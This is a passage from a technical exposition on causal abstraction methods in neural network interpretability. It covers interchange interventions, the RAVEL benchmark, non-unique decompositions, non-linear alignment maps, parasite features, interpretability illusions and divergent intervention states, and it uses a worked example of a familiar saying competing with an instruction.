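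A failed swap is ambiguous for a similar reason. A network might compute $A$ and $B$ in one layer and store only their difference in the next. The two-variable model would then pass in the earlier layer and fail in the later one, where a single-process model would pass. Failure in one layer therefore shows that the variables are not separate there, provided the search would have found them if they were.

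### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap that changes the output as predicted may also change other things. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures these side effects. It covers facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities, for example, has a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent. The researchers tested whether various methods could find a feature for one attribute in Llama2-7B, looking only at the residual stream at the last token of each name.

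Suppose a method proposes a feature for the continent. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and copy the feature from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then do the same with "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the source's value when the prompt asks about the target attribute. The Iso score, short for "isolate", is the share that preserve the base's value when the prompt asks about any of the others, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is

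$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}).$$

If a researcher applies both scores to each of two attributes, the four results correspond to Sternberg's four findings, with network features in place of task factors.

Ordinary distributed alignment search trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues also trained a multi-task version, which adds the average loss for the attributes that should stay the same:

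$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}^{(j)},$$

where $m$ is the number of other attributes. The table gives the overall scores in per cent for names and prompt wordings that were not in the training data. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero.

| Method | New names | New wordings |
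|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task version | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a swap that did nothing would average about 50%, with a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100%. The multi-task version beats that by 10 to 16 points, which is a real but modest separation. Each method can also raise one score at the expense of the other. Larger features generally gave higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores.

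How well the method separated two attributes depended on the layer and on the attributes. For the country feature found by the multi-task version, the Iso score rose from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. The method could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from any one method's training objective.

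Two attributes can have a low Iso score even if each has its own variable. For example, if a network works out the language from the country, changing the country should also change the language. To test for this, a researcher could copy the country from Tokyo while holding the language feature at its value for Paris. Such a dependence is a less plausible explanation for a low score on latitude and longitude because neither determines the other, although both have the same set of possible answers.

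A similar test for instruction overrides would need prompts that depend on only one of the two strengths. A famous saying without an instruction depends on $A$, and an instruction attached to an unfamiliar sentence depends on $B$. Copying the feature for $A$ should change the probability of the familiar ending in the first kind of prompt but not compliance in the second. If the familiar sub-process suppresses the instructed one, changing $A$ will also change $B$, and the two-variable model needs an arrow from $A$ to $B$ to predict this correctly.

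### What an accuracy below 100% licenses

Exact abstraction is all or nothing, and a single failed swap refutes it. Real networks will rarely pass, so researchers settle for approximate abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define it by adding three choices to the original equation: a measure of similarity between the two sides, a probability distribution $\mathbb{P}$ over interventions, and a statistic $\mathbb{S}$ that summarises the results:

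$$\mathbb{S}_{i \sim \mathbb{P}}\big[\mathsf{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)),\, \mathsf{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big].$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case in which the similarity is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the average. An analyst who worries about rare failures could report the worst case instead. The cut-off for a good enough approximation depends on how the result will be used. An engineer who plans to switch off a sub-process in a safety-critical product needs a stricter cut-off than a researcher looking for a promising layer.

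An accuracy of 90% means that the simpler model predicted the output in 90% of the swaps drawn from $\mathbb{P}$. It doesn't mean that the network follows the model on 90% of prompts, or that the model describes 90% of the mechanism. The choice of $\mathbb{P}$ can matter more than the score. In the illustration with 256 swaps, the model could mispredict all 20 swaps on which the single-process rival makes a different prediction and still have an accuracy of 92%. A claim about two variables therefore needs a separate accuracy for those swaps, and the rival's accuracy on them.

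The pattern of failures also affects what researchers can claim. If all the failures are on prompts with very long instructions, the two-variable model may still be an excellent approximation for short ones, and researchers can limit their claim to those. If the failures are scattered, the learned subspace may have missed part of a variable, or the network may combine the strengths by a rule other than $A > B$. Searching again with a larger subspace or a different rule can help tell these possibilities apart, as long as researchers measure the final accuracy on swaps they have not used before.

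## How many decompositions fit the same network

A network that stores only the margin $A - B$ fails the swap that copies one strength from prompt Q into prompt P. A network that stores both strengths passes, but this doesn't settle how to describe it, because the layer that stores them can be divided into variables in more than one way.

### Two models of one layer

Suppose that a layer stores $A$ and $B$ as two activations, so that its state is the vector $h = (A, B)$, and that the later layers output the familiar word if $A > B$. The two-variable model describes this layer exactly. Now define two other variables:

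$$\begin{pmatrix} I \\ M \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so } I = A \text{ and } M = A - B.$$

This recoding is linear and loses no information, since $B = I - M$. It gives a margin model of the same layer, in which the output depends on $M$ but not on $I$.

Both models contain a variable equal to $A$, but changing it also changes $B$ in only one of them. In the two-variable model, a researcher changes $A$ while holding $B$ fixed. In the margin model, the researcher changes $I$ while holding $M$ fixed, so $B$ has to change by the same amount.

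| Model | Variable raised by 1 | Variable held fixed | Movement of $(A, B)$ | Change in $A - B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable | $A$ | $B$ | $(1, 0)$ | $+1$ |
| Two-variable | $B$ | $A$ | $(0, 1)$ | $-1$ |
| Margin | $I$ | $M$ | $(1, 1)$ | $0$ |
| Margin | $M$ | $I$ | $(0, -1)$ | $+1$ |

Prompt P has the state $(3, 2)$ and prompt Q has the state $(1, 0)$. Copying $A$ from Q into P gives $(1, 2)$, and the network outputs the instructed word, as the two-variable model predicts. Copying $I$ from Q into P gives $(1, 0)$, and the network outputs the familiar word, as the margin model predicts for an idle variable. Each model correctly predicts the result of every swap of its own variables, so each has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Requiring linearity doesn't rule out either model, because both pairs of variables are linear functions of the same state.

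There are infinitely many such margin models, because the idle variable can be any sum $\alpha A + \beta B$ as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is not zero. Allowing only rotations excludes $I = A$, because the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ are not perpendicular, but it allows the total $A + B$ as the idle variable. Raising the total moves the state along $(1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1, -1)$, the direction the state moves when the margin rises. Distributed alignment search could therefore find either model in this layer, depending on which one the researcher specified.

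The range of values sometimes gives a reason to prefer one model. If $A$ and $B$ each run from 0 to 3 and every combination occurs on some prompt, swapping $A$ or $B$ always produces a state that the network also reaches without intervention. Copying $M$ from the state $(3, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$ while holding $I$ fixed produces $(0, -3)$, which no prompt produces. Of the 256 possible swaps of $M$, 80 push $B$ outside its range. If the later layers treat negative numbers as zero, the two strengths in $(0, -3)$ count as equal and the network outputs the instructed word, although the margin model predicts the familiar one. If the later layers compare the numbers unchanged, the margin model predicts the outcome of these swaps correctly too.

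### The circuits M and M*

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss two circuits for the equality task, a two-step circuit $\mathcal{M}$ and a one-step circuit $\mathcal{M}^*$, which are related in the same way. In $\mathcal{M}^*$, the answer $T$ corresponds to the margin, and the unused $E_1$, which records whether the first pair matches, corresponds to the idle variable.

The circuits agree on every input, but not after every intervention. Take the input $(0, 0, 0, 1)$, where only the first pair match:

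| Intervention | Output of $\mathcal{M}$ | Output of $\mathcal{M}^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite $E_1$ with 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overwrite $E_1$ with 0 and make $T$ equal 1 exactly when the second pair differ | no such operation | 1 |

The second row separates the circuits and the third makes $\mathcal{M}^*$ behave like $\mathcal{M}$. Whether $\mathcal{M}^*$ implements the two-step algorithm therefore depends on whether rewriting the function for $T$ counts as part of setting $E_1$. Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't count, and that an agent who used $\mathcal{M}^*$ would not have found the two-step solution. Their definition of abstraction under translation doesn't support this intuition, because every hypothetical question about $\mathcal{M}$ can be answered correctly using some operation on $\mathcal{M}^*$.

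*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also states that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where the low-level model represents each high-level variable, and that an abstraction of one model carries over to any one-to-one recoding of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states that even a given network and a given simpler model can have several alignment maps between them.

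### Any algorithm in any network

Once the recodings can be non-linear, far more models fit than these two. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network, under some one-to-one alignment map in each layer, if five assumptions hold:

1. *The possible inputs are countable.* Texts are, because each is a finite string of tokens.
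2. *Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.* No layer loses information about the prompt.
3. *Every output is reachable from every layer.* For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer.
4. *The algorithm fits inside the network.* Each of its variables can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
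5. *The network solves the task.* Without interventions, it gives the same outputs as the algorithm.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they take on some input, which includes the swaps that researchers use in practice.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. In a simplified version, the map assigns every prompt a code number, say 17 for P and 42 for Q, and writes that number into every recoded variable. This is possible because, by the second assumption, each prompt leaves a distinct trace in the layer. An ordinary run on P then has the recoded state $(17, 17)$, and a run on Q has $(42, 42)$. Each number in the state identifies the whole prompt, so any variable of any algorithm can be read from it.

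Copying the first variable from Q into P gives $(42, 17)$, a state that no ordinary run produces, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already in use. If the two-variable model predicts "heavy" for this swap, the map translates $(42, 17)$ into activations from which the remaining layers output "heavy". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Each swap can have its own, because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many suitable activations.

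The map is in effect a lookup table that contains the right answer for every swap. The network only needs to be able to produce each answer when given suitable activations. The same construction works for the margin model, or for an algorithm with seven competing processes, so passing the test under an unrestricted map is no evidence for any of them.

### What the learned maps could do

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps with distributed alignment search, replacing its usual rotation with a reversible neural network that can represent complicated one-to-one functions. They first used a version of the equality task in which each object is a vector of four numbers. A small three-layer network learned the task almost perfectly. They tested whether it computed both equalities, computed only the left one, or computed neither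 and had a copy of the first object as its only intermediate variable.

Their second task was the name task, with prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers looked for this variable in open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task.

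| Network | Algorithm | Alignment map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained equality network | both equalities | linear | drops substantially in the third layer |
| Trained equality network | both equalities | non-linear | near-perfect in every layer |
| Untrained equality network | both equalities | most complex non-linear | over 80% |
| Trained equality network | copy of first object | linear or non-linear | about 50% |
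| Untrained Pythia models, all sizes | name order | non-linear | about 100% |
| Trained Pythia models that fail the task | name order | non-linear | reduced, though the algorithm still aligns |

An untrained network has random weights, so it has learned nothing about equality or names. When the algorithm aligns with it at 80 or 100% accuracy, that accuracy must come from the map. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters don't satisfy the fifth assumption either, but the algorithm still aligns with them. Sutter and colleagues suggest that accuracy is lower in these models than in untrained ones because small models saturate late in training, which makes the information in their activations harder for the map to use.

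The linear results had seemed to show where the network stored the equalities, because accuracy fell in the last layer. With a more powerful, non-linear map, accuracy no longer fell there. Whether a researcher concludes that the variables are still present in the third layer therefore depends on which map they use.

A high score may reflect a powerful map, and the algorithm that stayed near 50% illustrates the opposite risk, that a low score may reflect a weak map. Further experiments indicated that the identity of the first object was still recoverable from the activations, and that the reversible network was probably too small to exploit it. The score alone would suggest that the network does not use this identity as a variable, since 50% is about what guessing would give on a task with two answers.

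Geiger, Harding and Icard say that Sutter and colleagues found the required manipulations strikingly hard to identify, and that this might make people reluctant to treat them as good causal explanations. This fits the first-object algorithm, but not the near-perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. The difficulty of finding spurious alignments therefore can't be relied on to keep them out of the literature.

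### Many explanations of a six-neuron network

The problem can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. One is to find a circuit and then interpret its parts, and the other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match it.

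Neither starting from circuits nor starting from algorithms gave a unique answer. Many different circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and for each circuit, several assignments of logic gates to neurons were consistent with the activations. When the researchers started from algorithms, they tested only two candidates, and both had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also matched several different sets of neurons.

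These alignments assigned variables to sets of neurons without rotating the activations first, so even the strictest common type of map allows rival explanations. But XOR is an extreme case, because its four possible inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A task with millions of distinct inputs would eliminate many more rivals, although it couldn't eliminate an exact recoding like $(I, M)$.

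Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour by the same method but propose different algorithms or locations. The two-variable model and the margin model are incompatible in this sense, whereas a description of a network's overall strategy and a description of its individual neurons can both be correct. Researchers could accept incompatible explanations that fit equally well and ask only that an explanation allow prediction or manipulation. Those who think that understanding requires a unique explanation need stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence at once.

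### Rocks and lookup tables

Philosophers faced a similar problem before anyone searched neural networks for algorithms. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple definitions of computation are trivial because almost any object satisfies them. For example, a rock passes through a series of states as it warms in the sun, and someone can label those states, in order, as the steps of a program. If implementing a program only requires states that correspond to its steps in the right order, the rock implements it.

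David Chalmers replied by requiring more structure. The program's state must consist of several parts, each part must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the physical parts must affect one another in the way the program's parts do. The labelled rock fails because its states are undivided and we can't tell from the labels what would have happened if one part of a state had been different.

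Geiger, Harding and Icard read the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger triviality argument. After recoding, the network does have separate parts, and it responds to interventions on them exactly as the algorithm requires. A defender of Chalmers could answer that these are not parts of the network, since in the proof every recoded variable carries information about the entire layer. That answer seems right, but it works only if there is a principled limit on what counts as a part, so the dispute becomes about which alignment maps to allow.

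Geiger, Harding and Icard also see a benefit in the theorem, which provides a method for controlling a network through concepts such as "the first pair match", however the network itself is organised. The resulting operations are modular. On an interventionist view, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation.

### Restricting the map

Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions. One reason is that later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction. A linear map also can't store an answer for every swap. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map with eight layers reached nearly perfect alignment at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. The linear map came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. Its accuracy roughly followed the model's own but was sometimes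 higher, so even a linear map may contribute part of the solution.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Their example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a verb is plural if its subject is female. Suppose that an activation $g$ is 1 for "woman" and $-1$ for "man", and that nothing later in the network reads it. Another activation $n$ makes the verb plural when it is positive, and equals $-0.5$ for both of these singular nouns. The states $(g, n)$ are then

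$$h_{\text{man}} = (-1, -0.5), \qquad h_{\text{woman}} = (1, -0.5).$$

A researcher runs the network on "man" and copies the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from "woman":

$$h' = h_{\text{man}} + v\,\big(v \cdot (h_{\text{woman}} - h_{\text{man}})\big) = (-1, -0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).$$

The verb becomes plural because the direction $v$ combines an activation that distinguishes the nouns with an unrelated one that controls the verb. The swap therefore only appears to reveal a mechanism that connects gender with number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one whenever both directions exist and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart, and they prove a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions.

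Researchers found the gender rule in Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. The same kind of map gave a more worrying result in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Earlier researchers had proposed that the model has a variable for carrying the one, but could not find it with rotations alone. The slightly more flexible map seemed to find it. For example, if the model is given the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 while it computes 27 + 64, it should answer 81 instead of 91.

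When the researchers removed the two dimensions that seemed to contain this variable, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% when they removed two random dimensions. They treat this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the supposed carry variable contributed almost nothing to ordinary addition even though it could control the answer, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Unlike the gender rule, a carry variable is something a reasonable person would look for, and high accuracy would have seemed to confirm it.

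*Limits on complexity.* A researcher could allow non-linear maps but prefer simpler ones. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect alignment as the 410-million-parameter model trained, so the complexity needed for a given accuracy seems to measure something about the network. But there is no principled point at which a map becomes too complex. Researchers had the same difficulty with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against complexity. Preferring simpler maps doesn't settle the choice between $(A, B)$ and $(I, M)$ either. Which pair requires the simpler map depends on how the layer stores them, and with the idle variable $A + B$ both models need only a rotation.

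*Random-network controls.* Training the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network shows how much accuracy the map can achieve by itself. This control would have revealed the problem with the eight-layer map, which did equally well on trained and untrained networks. It is less useful against the other problems. An untrained network contains neither $A$ nor $B$, so both models could beat the control by the same amount. A parasite feature could probably beat it too, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably controls a verb's number.

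Requiring each variable to have its own causes (selective influence) does more to distinguish the models. In a layer that stores $A$ and $B$, a more famous saying raises only $A$, and a firmer instruction raises only $B$. In the margin model, a more famous saying changes both $I$ and $M$. The requirement therefore favours the two-variable model.

Varying the prompt is not sufficient, however. Suppose a network computes only the margin and holds an unused copy of $A$. If an analyst defines $B$ as the difference between the two, $B$ will also depend only on the instruction, and the network will look exactly like one that compares two strengths when the prompt is varied.

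To tell these networks apart, a researcher has to disable whatever writes $A$ into the layer, such as a group of attention heads. In a network that compares $A$ with $B$, this moves the state along $(1, 0)$, which changes the margin and can change the answer. In a network with an unused copy, it moves the state along $(1, 1)$ and leaves the margin unchanged. Changing $A$ in the two-variable model also moves the state along $(1, 0)$, and changing $I$ in the margin model moves it along $(1, 1)$. A researcher can therefore tell which model is right from how earlier parts of the network write to the layer, but not from the layer's state alone.

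A map that works like a lookup table will fail on inputs it has no entries for. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This is the clearest sign in their experiments that the near-perfect scores did not reflect how the models handle names in general. The result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a map exists, not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. The maps did generalise to unseen prompts that reused the training names, so a test set of unseen prompts must also differ from the training set in relevant ways, here by using new names.

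### Control and prediction

If an alignment describes how a network really works, it should help predict when the network will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, retrieving knowledge and following instructions. They used two methods to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. One checks whether the key causal variables are present in the model's activations, and the other uses the values of those variables.

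They measured success with AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Both methods scored high on inputs like those used to develop them. On unfamiliar kinds of input, they did better than methods based on features that don't play a causal role. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a model that has learned to judge whether a price lies between two others and is then given prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The model tends to answer correctly when it applies the same internal algorithm to the new prices.

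These results support using causal variables located by linear maps, but they compare causal features with non-causal ones, not two causal models that fit the same layer. The variables $(A, B)$ and $(I, M)$ contain the same information, so an unrestricted predictor could do equally well with either pair. Prediction can separate the models only when something changes in how the network produces the variables. Suppose that fine-tuning makes a network respond more strongly to famous sayings and changes nothing else. An analyst using the two-variable model then has to revise only the function for $A$, while one using the margin model has to revise the functions for both $I$ and $M$.

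Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a similar distinction. They are inclined to accept abstraction under any translation as sufficient for implementation when the aim is to control one precisely defined behaviour, but they think more is needed to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using $\mathcal{M}$, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. We have no similar reason to expect a circuit to handle new inputs if it behaves like $\mathcal{M}$ only under elaborate manipulation. Prediction requires variables that are native to the system, meaning that the system itself assigns the right values to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard see this as a possible justification for restricting translations to linear maps, but expect the appropriate restriction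 to differ between brains and artificial networks.

Control and prediction are hard to separate in practice. An engineer who wants to switch off the familiar sub-process must do so on prompts that nobody has tested, so even control requires an alignment that works on them. The map in the proof can't be used for this, because constructing it requires knowing the correct result of every intervention in advance.

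## Whether an intervention reveals a process or creates one

Suppose an alignment map works on new sayings and new instructions, so that a swap reliably turns "heavy" into "fonder". The swap may still work through a route that the network never uses on ordinary prompts. The engineer could then control the output but would not have found the familiar sub-process.

### Waking a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It requires two directions in the same activation. One is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies between prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The other is dormant, meaning that it has about the same value on every prompt but would affect the output if changed.

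For a numerical version, let an activation be $(g, d)$. Its first entry $g$ is 1 for famous sayings and $-1$ for obscure ones, and is disconnected. Its second entry $d$ is always 0, but a positive value would favour the familiar ending. A researcher runs the network on an obscure saying and copies the component along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a famous one:

$$h' = (-1, 0) + v\,\big(v \cdot (2, 0)\big) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

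| Copied from the famous saying | New state | Effect on the familiar ending |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ only | $(1, 0)$ | none |
| $d$ only | $(-1, 0)$ | none |
| the whole activation | $(1, 0)$ | none |
| the component along $v$ | $(0, 1)$ | more likely |

Because $v$ is tilted, part of the difference in $g$ becomes a change in $d$, as with parasite features. A search that rewards only the right output does not penalize $v$ for this.

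Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small on the name task. The inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name came first, and the mover heads in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to copy the right name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier researchers had found that it contributes almost nothing. It computes 3,072 activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are disconnected from its output.

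Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this block that seemed to carry the order of the names. The researchers measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value of 0% means the swap changed nothing, and a value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. They also found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

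| What the researchers copied | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that later parts read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the unread part | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the unread part of each direction eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual direction's. Later layers collectively read the whole residual stream, so in the residual column "read" refers only to what the three main name-copying heads read.

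These results come from names, objects, places and sentence templates that were not used in the search, so testing on new data did not expose the problem. The search also found an effective direction after the MLP block's weights were replaced with random matrices. This means the existence of such a direction doesn't depend on anything the block learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT2-XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the whole block had almost no effect. They also showed that some methods of editing a fact in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to changing one direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

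### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these cases show how networks spread information over many activations, and argue that removing the part of a direction that the network doesn't read can lead researchers to reject good directions as well as bad ones.

Wu and colleagues use a small network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat $h_3$ as the faithful direction. Swapping $h_3$ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives the correct output, 5. Wu and colleagues split this direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into a part that doesn't affect the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a part that does, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Using only the part that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the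 faithful direction fails the test.

That result depends on leaving the read part shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, a swap along it gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The example doesn't show that the test works either. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, because the network has only one output number and so reads only one direction.

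Their point about coordinates is harder to answer. The part of $h$ along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ contributes $x$ to the output, and the perpendicular part contributes zero. The same is true of $h_3$, so the network's behaviour doesn't show that either one is the real route. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network. They reply that in a language model, an equivalent redescription would have to mix activations from the MLP block with the residual stream, and they consider the boundaries between such components meaningful.

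Wu and colleagues also find the experiments weak because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they would count as finding nothing. The model's preference for one of two answers can halve without changing its answer, as when that answer's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often carry one signal, so three contributions of this size could change the answer. A more serious weakness is that each direction in the factual experiments came from a single pair of facts, and nobody tested whether it would work on others.

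Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and obtained similar accuracies, 4% for the MLP block and 70% for the residual stream. The remaining dispute is whether an effect near zero for the whole block means that the block takes no part in the task or that it contains two subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think near-exact cancellation should be rare, though opposing contributions in general seem common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's study of 18 models, in which contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as those for it. But that finding concerns whole models and doesn't imply exact cancellation within one block.

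Cancellation matters for instruction overrides because a layer that really stores two opposing strengths behaves similarly. Copying the whole state from prompt Q into prompt P leaves the answer at "fonder", while copying only $A$ gives $(1, 2)$ and "heavy". A larger effect from a part than from the whole is therefore not enough to diagnose an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that even the supposedly faithful residual direction had more effect than the whole residual stream. Removing the unread part is more informative here, because a direction that later layers read should keep its effect.

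### States outside the normal range

The state $(0, 1)$ in the numerical example never occurs on an ordinary prompt. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call a changed state divergent if it lies outside the set of natural states for the researcher's intended result.

Swaps easily produce divergent states. If natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero, copying the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ into $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from zero and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates is closed under every such swap. For $A$ and $B$, a box means that every combination of strengths occurs naturally. Researchers can get closer to this by pairing both famous and obscure sayings with weak and strong instructions.

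To measure divergence, Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to become another. For equal sets of natural states $h_i$ and changed states $\hat h_i$,

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i - \hat h_{\pi(i)} \rVert,$$

where $\pi$ pairs each natural state with one changed state. The distance between two natural sets serves as a baseline. Adding an average difference between two conditions, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder and swapping subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search all exceeded the baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the conclusions of earlier studies wrong.

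Other checks are simpler but easier to misread. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a change can activate a dormant pathway even when it is no larger than the natural difference between two prompts. In the numerical example, the swap moves the state by 1.41, while the two natural states are 2 apart. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the natural spread in each direction. It flags values above 2 by default, but the typical distance for $n$ independent, normally distributed activations is about $\sqrt{n}$, so researchers should set the threshold from natural states.

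Intervening at a control position helps rule out general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on Gemma 3 shifted activations by similar amounts at two neighbouring positions but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence. General disruption would not explain this difference, but a dormant pathway at one position still could.

Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it does not affect later layers. For example, if the next operation multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, an extra change $\delta$ with $W\delta = 0$ has no effect, since $W(h + \delta) = Wh$. A change can also be harmless when the network uses only a value's sign and the change preserves that sign. But a change that cancels in the final output may still alter intermediate steps, so whether it is harmless depends on the claim.

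Grant and colleagues give an example where it is not harmless. A small network has three hidden units, which output zero when their input is negative, and a positive total means class A. The third unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is 0 for all four natural states. The researchers add the average difference between classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to each of the two class B states. Both now count as class A, but for different reasons:

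| Class B state | After the addition | Hidden units | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | $(0, 0, 0.5)$ | third unit, never naturally active |
| $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | $(0.25, 0, 0)$ | first unit, as on some natural inputs |

They suggest projecting the changed state onto the region between natural class A states to remove such effects. But in this example the projection removes both effects, including the one through the ordinary unit, because the midpoint of the two class A states scores 0. They also recommend checking which units become active, and this check separates the two cases correctly.

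To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues trained alignments with an additional loss. It pulls each changed state $\hat h$ towards $\bar h$, the average of natural states that have the values the swap was meant to produce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - \bar h \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, \bar h).$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this loss reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, replacing the usual loss with a version of this one cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with less divergence also worked better on unfamiliar classes in those data. But an intervention that causes less divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) makes the same criticism and tests detectors on interventions whose route is known.

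### Processes that single interventions miss

Researchers can also miss a process that is there. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a standard philosophical example of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so researchers who remove one cause at a time find none. In pre-emption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if she had missed.

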